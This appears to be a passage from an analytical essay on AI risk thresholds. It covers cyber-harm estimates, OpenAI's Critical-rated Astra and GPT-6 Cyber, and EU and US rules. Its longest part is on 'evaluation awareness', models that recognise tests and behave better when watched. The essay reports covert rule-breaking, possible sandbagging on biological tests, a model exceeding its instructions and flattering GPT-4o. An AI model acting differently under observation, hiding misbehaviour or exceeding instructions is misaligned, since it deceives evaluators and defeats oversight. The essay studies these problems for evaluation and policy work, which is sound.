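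Suppose criminals make 200,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000, so the yearly damage is $1 billion. A new model can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended companies. If the public could use it, attempts would rise to 300,000 and the success rate to 2%, raising the damage by $2 billion to $3 billion. If the developer gives access only to approved security firms and the exposure factor is 0.05, the added damage would be 5% of that $2 billion, or $100 million.

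The model crosses OpenAI's High threshold under either form of access, because its abilities are the same in both cases. If severe damage starts at $1 billion a year, only the public release crosses a threshold based on damage. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't give a figure, so the $1 billion is an assumption, as are the other numbers in the example.

The same improvement in ability can also have very different effects on damage, depending on how an attack works. An attack may need several stages to succeed, so the chances multiply. If four stages succeed 50%, 40%, 20% and 25% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time, and a model that doubles the chance at any one stage raises that to 2%. But a hacker often has several ways in and needs only one to work. If tricking an employee works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time, and the two are independent,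 at least one works 44% of the time. Doubling the success rate for software flaws raises this only to 58%.

Developers can test abilities before release without knowing how many criminals will use the model, which is a large practical advantage because estimates of damage are so uncertain. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. Anterola and colleagues take their evidence on ability from a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, and they caution that it doesn't directly measure success against real companies. They describe their inputs as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

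They suggest that developers use the expected damage calculation to set the capability threshold, rather than to decide each release. Evaluators could then test for that threshold in the ordinary way. European toxicologists did something similar when they set the limit for eggshell thinning at the point where more eggs crack. Setting a threshold is probably the best use of a damage estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten. The threshold would need revising whenever access changed, because a capability level that is tolerable when only a hundred approved customers have access may not be when the public does.

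Whether a model crosses a harm limit also depends on the reference point. Google DeepMind's policy compares the damage with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's considers "marginal risk", which takes account of what other developers do. Considering marginal risk seems reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available, but it can miss harm that accumulates across releases. Suppose five companies each release a model that adds $400 million to existing yearly damage. Each model stays below a $1 billion limit when measured against its rivals, but the third release brings the total to $1.2 billion when measured against a world without generative AI. Harm can build up unnoticed in the same way when a developer compares each update only with the previous one.

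Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy mentioned models that could greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, but said the exact threshold and necessary safeguards weren't yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped this category, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but its policy doesn't commit it to adding safeguards, whatever the results. Anthropic was right not to invent a precise number, but without the category, outsiders can't check its response to a worrying result against anything it had promised.

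AI research done by AI systems is harder to link to a specific harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold based on the pace of progress. Evaluators would choose a measure of AI progress, estimate its usual trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend. Crossing the threshold would show a detectable change, but someone would still have to explain why a given acceleration is dangerous.

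### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is precautionary classification, in which a developer applies some or all of the safeguards for a threshold before establishing that the model crosses that threshold. The burden of proof then falls on whoever says the model is safe.

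The rule matters most when a test is small. Suppose a model crosses a threshold if it can solve at least half of a certain kind of hacking task. It solves 7 out of 20, or 35%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 59%. The interval includes 50%, so the model could be on either side of the threshold, and a cautious developer would add the safeguards. If it had solved 70 out of 200, the interval would run from about 28% to 42%, and the developer could treat the model as below the threshold.

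A larger sample doesn't help if the test underestimates the model. If evaluators don't give the model the right tools or enough time, a low score shows only what it did under those conditions. In practice, the decision not to rule something out depends on how much the evaluators trust their methods as well as on the confidence interval.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's evidence began with Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

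Experts then tried it on better-protected software. It found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that ran when someone opened a web page file. It also found a way for an ordinary operating system user to gain full control of the computer.

These results are impressive, but the decision still required interpretation. The definition refers to many critical systems, while the expert assessments OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system. The definition also requires the model to work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI says in its summary that nobody had to guide each step, which is a slightly weaker claim. OpenAI may well have had further evidence, and it resolved the doubt in favour of more safeguards. A developer under greater pressure to release could use the same loose wording to reach the opposite conclusion.

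OpenAI released Astra even though it crossed the threshold, because the company judged that its safeguards met the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In a test where people tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring that could stop suspicious work. Failing to refuse 8.5% of requests would probably be unacceptable if refusal were the only safeguard, so OpenAI's judgment depends heavily on how well the other safeguards work. OpenAI accepted that these other safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate users, including people defending their own systems.

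In November OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to selected customers. It had rated the previous version High. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, of which 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers with proposed repairs. A capability rating doesn't distinguish defenders who use such a model to repair software from criminals who might use it to break in, so OpenAI has to make that distinction when it approves customers.

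OpenAI released models that had crossed its highest cyber threshold but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct. Safeguards against outsiders don't help much if the model itself exceeds its instructions. Capability thresholds can indicate how bad misbehaviour might be, but not how often it will happen.

### One model above the threshold and one below

OpenAI rated both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, as Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical weapons. Only Astra reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of AI. thezvi lists the self-improvement tests, which include finding out why a research experiment failed, writing faster code for OpenAI's chips, and training a small language model in less time.

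A threshold can put models that differ only slightly into different categories, so the two models may be closer than their labels suggest. According to thezvi, they were very close on OpenAI's general capability index, though some other tests showed substantial gaps. He thinks the self-improvement tests are too incomplete on their own but adequate when combined with the company's experience of using the models. If so, the verdict rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't easily inspect.

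The biological results were harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for the High threshold and slightly better on those for Critical. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Two experts rated the model's ideas for threats as weak overall. OpenAI kept it below Critical, and thezvi doubts that it belongs at Critical but isn't certain, partly because the model may have recognised the tests and held back.

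OpenAI said it was starting to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical biological threshold, and that this work included four detailed scenarios of how harm might occur. This is sensible, because safeguards take time to build and the next model could cross the threshold before they are ready. But OpenAI could have explained more fully why it judged that the current model had not crossed the threshold. It could have said which result would have changed that judgment, and how it weighed the outside evaluator who found large improvements.

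### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act both concern risks that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, as Anterola and colleagues explain. These figures set how large a catastrophe has to be, but not how probable it must be before a developer has to act, and a one-in-ten chance of 51 deaths is very different from a one-in-a-billion chance. Such a definition can also exclude smaller harms that add up to a large total. SB-53 counts property damage from a single incident, so 10,000 separate frauds that cost $200,000 each would not reach the threshold, although together they cost $2 billion.

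The European Union leaves more of the measurement to developers. Companies can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for powerful general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter requires developers to define measurable tiers for the main severe risks. They must base these tiers on a model's capabilities and may also use its tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

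Developers then have to explain which risks they accept and why, and they should proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also leave room for error, for example because a test may have underestimated the model or people may find ways to improve it after release. The code's term for this allowance for uncertainty is "safety margin", which doesn't mean an amount of worsening that developers may accept. The code doesn't specify where to put the tiers or how large the allowance should be. Developers have to give reasons that the EU's AI Office can examine, so the office's willingness to reject weak arguments will matter more than the code's wording.

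The code also has a simpler route for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The developer must know the reference model well, and that model must either predate the code or have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The new model must not create materially different ways for harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick capability tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no other difference that would increase the risk, for instance in the model's tendencies or safeguards. A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside evaluators.

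The condition on test scores resembles a non-inferiority test with almost no margin, so finding no significant difference on a small test should not be enough to meet it. The code allows small capability gains that don't materially increase the risk, so someone again has to decide what is material.

Capability tests would also reveal little about a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, whose reported problem was its conduct. Only the condition about other known differences would apply, and that depends on the developer having looked for such differences.

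The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, applies to AI systems more generally and comes closest to separating effect from damage. Under Article 5, a system is illegal if it meets all four of the following conditions. It must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must be intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

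A deceptive chatbot that talks a user into a $10 subscription may distort the user's decision, but the harm is probably too small to count as significant. The harm would be significant if the chatbot used the same techniques to persuade someone to stop taking heart medicine. This ban would not cover a model that gives accurate instructions for a poison to someone who has already decided to kill, because the model could contribute to a death without distorting anyone's decision. Other laws might cover it.

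To apply the ban, a regulator therefore needs evidence that manipulative replies affect what people do and that the result is likely to be serious. Most AI evaluations measure effects much further removed from injury. Because the ban covers harm that is "reasonably likely", the regulator doesn't have to wait for an injury. The Act's introductory text also says that significant harm can build up over time, which would in principle cover a chatbot that damages a user's health or finances through many small effects. Proving this would take long studies of users, which developers rarely run.

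The flattering version of GPT-4o would have been hard to judge under the Act. It urged people to act on impulse, and some of them could have been seriously hurt. But OpenAI said that it had not intended this behaviour, and lawyers could dispute whether flattery that emerges from training is "purposefully" manipulative, even though the Act does not require the effect on behaviour to be intended. They could also argue about "materially", "appreciably" and "significant", because the Act sets no numerical threshold for any of them. Fixed thresholds would be easier to apply but would suit few cases, since the same small distortion can lead one person to waste an hour and another to lose their savings.

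### Thresholds for training

Tests before release come too late for harms that a model causes during training. On 28 September, the day it announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes the idea of a safety case from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls it a long-term aim and admits that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

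On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, and developers would move the limits as safeguards improved. OpenAI suggested comparing models using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

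Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

$p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers could measure perplexity very precisely and with little compute if they agreed on the text and on how to divide it into tokens.

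Perplexity is only indirectly related to harm, however. Two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how easily people can monitor them, because developers train them differently afterwards. A limit on perplexity could still be a useful trigger for closer examination, much as an early change in the liver prompts a toxicologist to look for disease. To use it as a harm threshold, developers would first have to show that monitoring tends to fail below a certain perplexity.

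OpenAI also argued that common limits would let developers be careful without falling behind rivals, and cited the cost of its own pause in September. That is a good reason for limits that apply to everyone, but the same competition is a reason not to let the companies set the numbers alone. When proposing a limit, each company would know whether its own next model was likely to exceed it.

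## When the model recognises that it is being tested

Margins and capability thresholds are only useful if a model behaves in tests much as it does in ordinary use. A model that picks up signs of a test may behave differently in response. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", a term that doesn't imply consciousness. A model counts as aware if it writes that it may be in a test. Some researchers also count a model as aware if its internal activity differs between test prompts and ordinary ones.

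In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn writes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model that his company, Apollo Research, saw suggest unprompted that it might be in a test. It did so in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Apollo, which tests models for deception, later compared an early and a late stage in the training of an experimental OpenAI model and found that the rate had risen from 2% to 20.6%.

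### How recognition can hide a harmful change

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases that it recognises as tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises a share $r$ of the test cases, evaluators will measure a rate of

$$m = r \times 1\% + (1-r)\times 5\%$$

When the model recognises 20% of cases as tests, the measured rate is 4.2%. If an update raises recognition to 60% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 2.6%. The update looks like a clear improvement, but the model acts exactly as before when it doesn't suspect a test.

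An update could even make the model worse and still look better. If misbehaviour in unrecognised cases rose from 5% to 8%, the measured rate would be 3.8%, below the original 4.2%. Given enough prompts, the update would pass a non-inferiority test with any margin, because extra prompts would make the estimate of the measured rate more precise without bringing it closer to the rate in unrecognised cases.

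The risk to users also depends on how often the model suspects a test in real use. If it does so in 10% of real conversations, the true rate is 4.6%. In general, a test understates the rate by

$$(r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{use}})(b-a)$$

where $a$ is the rate of misbehaviour in recognised cases and $b$ is the rate in the others. A model that suspected a test equally often everywhere would cause no error of this kind.

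These calculations assume that recognition causes the better behaviour, but the two may only occur together. For example, crude requests may be both easy to recognise as tests and easy to refuse. An update that made the model recognise more tests would then leave the measured rate at 4.2%, since each request would get the same kind of reply as before. Evaluators could distinguish these explanations by splitting each version's results into tests the model recognised and tests it didn't.

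| | Baseline, recognised (20% of cases) | Baseline, other cases (80%) | Update, recognised (60% of cases) | Update, other cases (40%) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition causes the better behaviour | 1% | 5% | 1% | 5% | Falls from 4.2% to 2.6% |
| Recognition only accompanies it | 1% | 5% | 3.7% | 5% | Stays at 4.2% |

The 3.7% in the second row is an average over the cases that both versions recognise, which go wrong 1% of the time, and the newly recognised cases, which still go wrong 5% of the time.

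Evaluation awareness is a response to the test itself, so its effects may disappear once people start using the model. Biological adaptation doesn't usually depend on being examined in this way; a rat's liver makes extra enzyme in response to a chemical whether or not anyone examines the rat. Laboratory animals can also react to the experiment itself, because handling stresses them, but toxicologists handle the control animals in the same way, so the stress affects both groups. Evaluators can give the original and updated models the same prompts, but the effect of recognition won't cancel out if the updated model recognises more of them as tests.

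### Statements, questions and activations

Researchers most often measure evaluation awareness from what a model writes. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, a written series of intermediate steps, before they answer. A judge reads it and flags any passage about whether the situation is a test. Other people can easily check these passages, but developers often withhold the full reasoning or release only a summary. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how a model's circumstances affect its behaviour, covers stated awareness only in models whose reasoning was consistently available.

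A model can also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrated this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using coding models they had trained to add type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a program expects) more often in test-like settings. They then removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning. It still used 7.0% more type hints in tests, and a smaller replication with another model left a gap of 65.3%. Because the researchers deliberately trained this behaviour, their result shows that unstated awareness is possible but not how common it is.

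Another method is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 conversations and 37 open-weight models. Each model's score, called the AUROC, is the probability that it rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Of these models, 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17 to its score, whereas a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

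Asking a model directly whether it is being tested has two weaknesses. A model that can answer the question may never consider it unless asked, and it may answer correctly for a superficial reason. Nayan and colleagues examined the second problem with 5,733 prompts whose layout did not reliably indicate their purpose. Some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions, and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than guessing, because it called almost everything in a benchmark layout a test.

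Researchers can also look for awareness in a model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts that were alike except that one version in each pair suggested a real user and the other an evaluator. They averaged the differences between the activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\bigl(a(x_i^{\text{use}})-a(x_i^{\text{test}})\bigr)$$

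Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations at one layer of the model after it has read prompt $x$. The result, $v$, points from "test" towards "use". To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along this direction, a method called linear probing. In all six models they studied, the best layer separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

The same six models rarely wrote that they were being tested. For each model, a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of replies to 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. The judge's scores correlated only weakly with the probe's. The strongest rank correlation across prompts was 0.188, in a model where random directions reached 0.134. An evaluator could therefore learn almost nothing from the probe about which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested.

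The disagreement is easier to understand if we separate the information a model has from the information it uses. A probe can find a difference in the activations that doesn't affect the reply. It may also find something other than awareness. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark prompts and the real conversations differed in topic, style and length, although the prompts they used to build the probe did not. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, an earlier study of Llama-3.3-70B, found that probes correctly classified existing safety tests. It suggests that such tests already look artificial to the model, but here too the probes may have partly picked up the tests' subject matter.

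Nayan and colleagues found equally little agreement when they compared six measures across their models. Only one of the 15 pairs had a statistically significant correlation. In that pair, models that were better at spotting test conversations changed their replies less when a harmful request was framed differently (rank correlation −0.79). Skill at spotting tests correlated only weakly with the probe (−0.11) and with performance on the prompts that separated purpose from layout (−0.18). With about 35 models, though, a study can reliably detect only correlations stronger than about 0.46, so weaker correlations may well exist.

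The choice of measure also affects forecasts. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes find a stronger signal in larger models, across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. But the main analysis excludes the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend. The paper cites possible contamination of their training data as the reason. Excluding them makes the claimed law much less general.

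### Does recognition change behaviour?

Some of the best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from a 2025 study of training against scheming by Schoen and colleagues, who worked with OpenAI. According to Hobbhahn, one of the researchers, they took reasoning in which a model had recognised a test, deleted the recognition and let the model continue. The model then took more covert actions (secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information). When they inserted such recognition into reasoning that had lacked it, covert actions fell. The changes were statistically clear, but some covert behaviour remained after the insertion and some good behaviour remained after the deletion, so recognition was only part of the explanation.

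Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff reached a different conclusion in 2026 with a similar method. They inserted or removed sentences about being tested partway through the reasoning of eight open-weight models, on four benchmarks. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), an unreviewed technical report, summarises their results. The effect size, measured by Cohen's ω, was at most 0.06 for inserting a sentence and at most 0.12 for removing one. By convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. Where models mentioned a test of their own accord, their behaviour differed by at most 3.7 percentage points.

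"Small" on this scale doesn't mean tolerable. For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest form of the measure is

$$\omega = \frac{|p_1-p_0|}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

where $p_0$ is the rate before the change and $p_1$ the rate after it. If a model normally misbehaves 5% of the time, an ω of 0.12 is a change of about 2.6 points. That would be more than enough to exceed a margin of 1 point, so even Knecht and colleagues' results don't show that evaluators can ignore awareness.

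Both teams edited the models' reasoning, so the basic technique is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. The models and tasks probably matter more. Schoen and colleagues tested for covert actions in OpenAI models, and some of the training they studied had at least doubled the rate of stated awareness of being tested. Knecht and colleagues used open-weight models and other benchmarks. The details of the edits may matter too, because Schoen and colleagues inserted reasoning that the model had written in another test, which may influence it more than an added sentence. In both studies, the models may still have recognised the test internally after their statements of awareness were deleted, so the true effect could be larger than the measured one.

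A third team, Aranguri and Bloom, edited nothing and looked for replies in which the model spontaneously mentioned that it might be being tested. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that, in their 2026 study of open-weight models, about 3% to 6% of replies to safety tests did so, and that these replies refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even if recognition caused the whole difference, an 18-point effect in 6% of replies would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point. This may be why studies find little effect when they average over all replies but a large one when they look at the replies that mention a test. These figures don't measure the effect of recognition in replies where the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

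The gap in refusal rates may also come from differences between the requests. In an invented example, a model refuses a crude request 90% of the time and mentions a test in 10% of its replies. It refuses a subtler request 50% of the time and mentions a test in 1% of its replies. For each request, the model refuses equally often whether or not it mentions a test. But if evaluators pool 100 replies to each request, the model refuses in 86% of the replies that mention a test and 69% of the rest, a 17-point gap even though recognising the test had no effect on refusals.

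Bharadwaj and Kirk avoided this problem by comparing replies to the same request. They gave 444 harmful requests to versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes many stages of its training, and collected eight replies to each. On the benchmark where they made the comparison, the difference in refusals varied widely between stages. It seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but the data were so noisy that the trend is weak evidence. Stated awareness rose more clearly in that period, by about half on average. Some of it was probably imitation, because 21% of the example replies to a set of safety prompts in the earlier fine-tuning data already mentioned a test.

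Other researchers tell a model that it is in a test. When Jonnalagadda did this, Qwen3-235B refused 5.4 points more often on a set of alignment tests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 6.7 points less often. Four other models showed no clear change. An average over the six would have hidden both effects. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, by Abdelnabi and Salem, also found that altering the activations associated with test awareness affected safety differently in different models.

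Jonnalagadda then examined whether Qwen's extra refusals depended on its remarks about being tested. In a first sample, refusals rose by 22 points more on prompts where the instruction had also led to such a remark. In a planned repeat with new prompts, the estimate was −1.7 points, with an interval from −17.5 to 13.9. The first result was probably a fluke or a large overestimate. The repeat rules out an effect as large as 22 points but not one of 10, so it does not show that the remarks are unconnected with behaviour.

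Nayan and colleagues found that models sometimes behave worse when a situation seems artificial. They gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of matched prompts. It refused 16.5% of those that described the task as real and 10.7% of those that called it hypothetical. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous replies. Outright compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%), so the model didn't become more helpful to wrongdoers. But a test that seems artificial could still overstate how often a model fails to refuse in ordinary use.

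In one experiment with 200 harmful requests and 35 models, the models complied on average with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the reply, and 12.2% when it stressed that the situation was real. It is hard to explain why both messages lowered compliance if belief in a test is what makes models careful, because the messages should then have had opposite effects. Perhaps any reminder that the reply has consequences makes models more cautious. The results also depended on the scoring method. Across 140 combinations of model and framing, scoring with a judge model gave 21 significant effects, while scoring with a keyword search gave one.

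The kind of test that a model suspects may explain some of these conflicts. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. In Qwen3-32B, the compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher for replies with the first kind of remark than for replies with the second. A model that suspects a test of ability may try to show what it can do, even if the task is harmful. A study that counts both kinds of remark as "awareness" could find that compliance rises, falls or stays the same, depending on how its tests look.

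Together, the experiments show that recognising a test can change some models' behaviour enough to matter to an evaluator with a small margin. Evaluators have to measure the effect for the model and harm in question rather than apply a standard correction, because even the direction of the effect varies.

### What developers and outside evaluators report

Anthropic has tried to measure the effect in its own models by suppressing the activations associated with awareness of being tested. In Claude Opus 4.6, this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever sets the model up, and had limited effects on other tests. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test,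 in which case the same suspicion would also protect people in real use.

The second explanation is plausible, since a request that looks staged to an evaluator may also look staged when a criminal sends it. thezvi remarks that this explanation should not be hard to test. One way would be to measure how often the model becomes suspicious when real users attempt misuse. If it becomes suspicious as often as in the tests, $r_{\text{test}}$ and $r_{\text{use}}$ are equal and the measured rate needs no correction.

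Apollo Research also tested early versions of Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misalignment in its preliminary tests. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Heidari and colleagues describe this as an outside evaluator declining to give an assessment. Apollo considered good results from those tests weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but did not say that the model was unsafe.

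METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, Opus 4.6. The report claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR rated its agreement with that claim as uncertain, and its main concern about the assessment was evaluation awareness.

The problem persists in later models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that stated awareness of being tested was significantly higher than in earlier models, and that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. These two findings don't show how much of the improvement would remain if the model recognised fewer tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, not all of which it put into words.

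### What evaluators can do

Evaluators can run matched tests that pose the same temptation or request but differ in realism. Suppose a model recognises 60% of cases as tests in an ordinary version and 10% in a more realistic one, and misbehaves in 2.6% and 4.6% of cases respectively. Misbehaviour rises by 2 percentage points as recognition falls by 50, so at zero recognition it should be about 5%. That is the correct rate in this invented example, and the evaluator would still reach it if their measure missed half of the recognised cases in both tests, because extrapolating from measured recognition rates of 30% and 5% gives the same result.

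The estimate fails if making the test more realistic reduces the model's stated recognition more than its true recognition. Suppose true recognition falls only from 60% to 40%, while stated recognition falls to 10%. The realistic test would show misbehaviour in 3.4% of cases, and the same calculation would give about 3.6% at zero recognition, well below the true 5%. Hobbhahn worries that every remedy could make awareness less visible without reducing it. Ivanov, who builds alignment tests, has seen some sign of this. He found that one set of realism measures worked well at reducing stated awareness, but looked less effective when models had to classify the transcripts directly.

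Realism is also hard to achieve. Hobbhahn recalls a test in which an OpenAI model was told about its planned successor. The model would not accept that a system with that name existed, so his team had to rebuild the scenario around its mistaken beliefs. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. An evaluator could therefore spend weeks writing convincing company emails, and the model could still recognise the test if no real user would ask for the task.

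Like any comparison, matched tests also need a null test. When Nayan and colleagues ran identical harmless prompts twice, the results differed by at most 0.8 points, far less than the shifts they saw with harmful requests. They recommend reporting both the direction and size of each difference for each kind of cue. Otherwise a model that becomes more careful and one that becomes less careful would get the same score.

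An easier step, which requires no new tests, is to report results separately for cases with and without signs of awareness. This would show the difference between the two rows of the earlier table. But the group without signs will usually include some cases where the model recognised the test without saying so. If true recognition is 60% and the judge catches only half of those cases, the remaining group will show misbehaviour in 3.3% of cases, not 5%. The split can also confuse the effect of awareness with the difference between crude and subtle requests, so evaluators should compare replies to the same prompt where they can. That takes many replies per prompt when only a few in a hundred replies mention a test.

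Evaluators can avoid much of the artificiality by taking real conversations, removing personal details and having the updated model write the next reply. OpenAI has built tests this way that models could barely distinguish from ordinary use. Evaluators don't have to guess what a realistic request looks like, and the mix of requests matches what people ask.

But even a large sample of real conversations may contain no examples of the rarest and worst harms. The user's later messages in a replayed conversation are also replies to the old model, so they don't show how a conversation with the new model would have gone. Tasks in which a model takes actions are even harder to replay, because evaluators need a convincing copy of the files and services involved. Monitoring after release solves these last two problems, but by then users bear the risk. Outside evaluators usually have no access to real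 conversations, and privacy is a good reason not to share them freely.

When none of this removes the doubt, evaluators can add an allowance for recognition before they compare the result with the margin. The margin should stay the same, since recognition doesn't make harm more tolerable. Suppose the confidence interval for a rise in misbehaviour runs from −0.5 to 0.7 points and the margin is 1 point, so the update passes. If the updated model recognises 60% of tests and the baseline 20%, and recognition lowers misbehaviour by 4 points, the comparison understates the rise by (0.6 − 0.2) × 4 = 1.6 points. Adding this raises the upper end of the interval to 2.3 points, and the update fails.

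The size of the allowance depends on quantities that evaluators can rarely measure well. If the model recognised 60% of cases as tests and misbehaved in 5% of the rest, its misbehaviour rate if it had recognised none could be anywhere from 2% to 62%, unless evaluators assume something about how it would have acted in the cases it recognised. An allowance that covered the whole range would fail every update. Evaluators have to justify a smaller allowance with evidence such as matched tests, and state it before they see the results.

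Evaluators can also withhold a verdict, as Apollo in effect did. This is more honest than passing a model on evidence they don't trust, but it leaves the decision about release to someone else. If the developer has to show the model is safe, a missing verdict should stop the release, or at least delay it until better tests exist. If critics have to show harm, a missing verdict doesn't affect the release, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without one from Apollo. Withholding a verdict only because a model often says it is being tested also treats it more harshly than a model that recognises tests just as often but doesn't say so, although the evidence about the second model is no better.

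## When training and selection aim at the measure

Test results can mislead evaluators even if the model never suspects a test, because developers choose and train models partly by their scores. Suppose a developer promises to release an update only if it raises the rate of harmful replies by less than 1 point. If the developer then trains and selects updates to meet that limit, it rewards anything that lowers the measured rate, including luck, familiarity with the prompts and mistakes by the judge.

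This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary economics in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

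*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. If the measure is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, the highest scores will mostly come from those errors.

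A flawed measure is dangerous when its errors favour some replies over others. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example of a harmless flaw, a scorer that adds the same constant to every score. It ranks replies exactly as a perfect scorer would, so nobody can gain by exploiting it.

### Choosing the luckiest checkpoint

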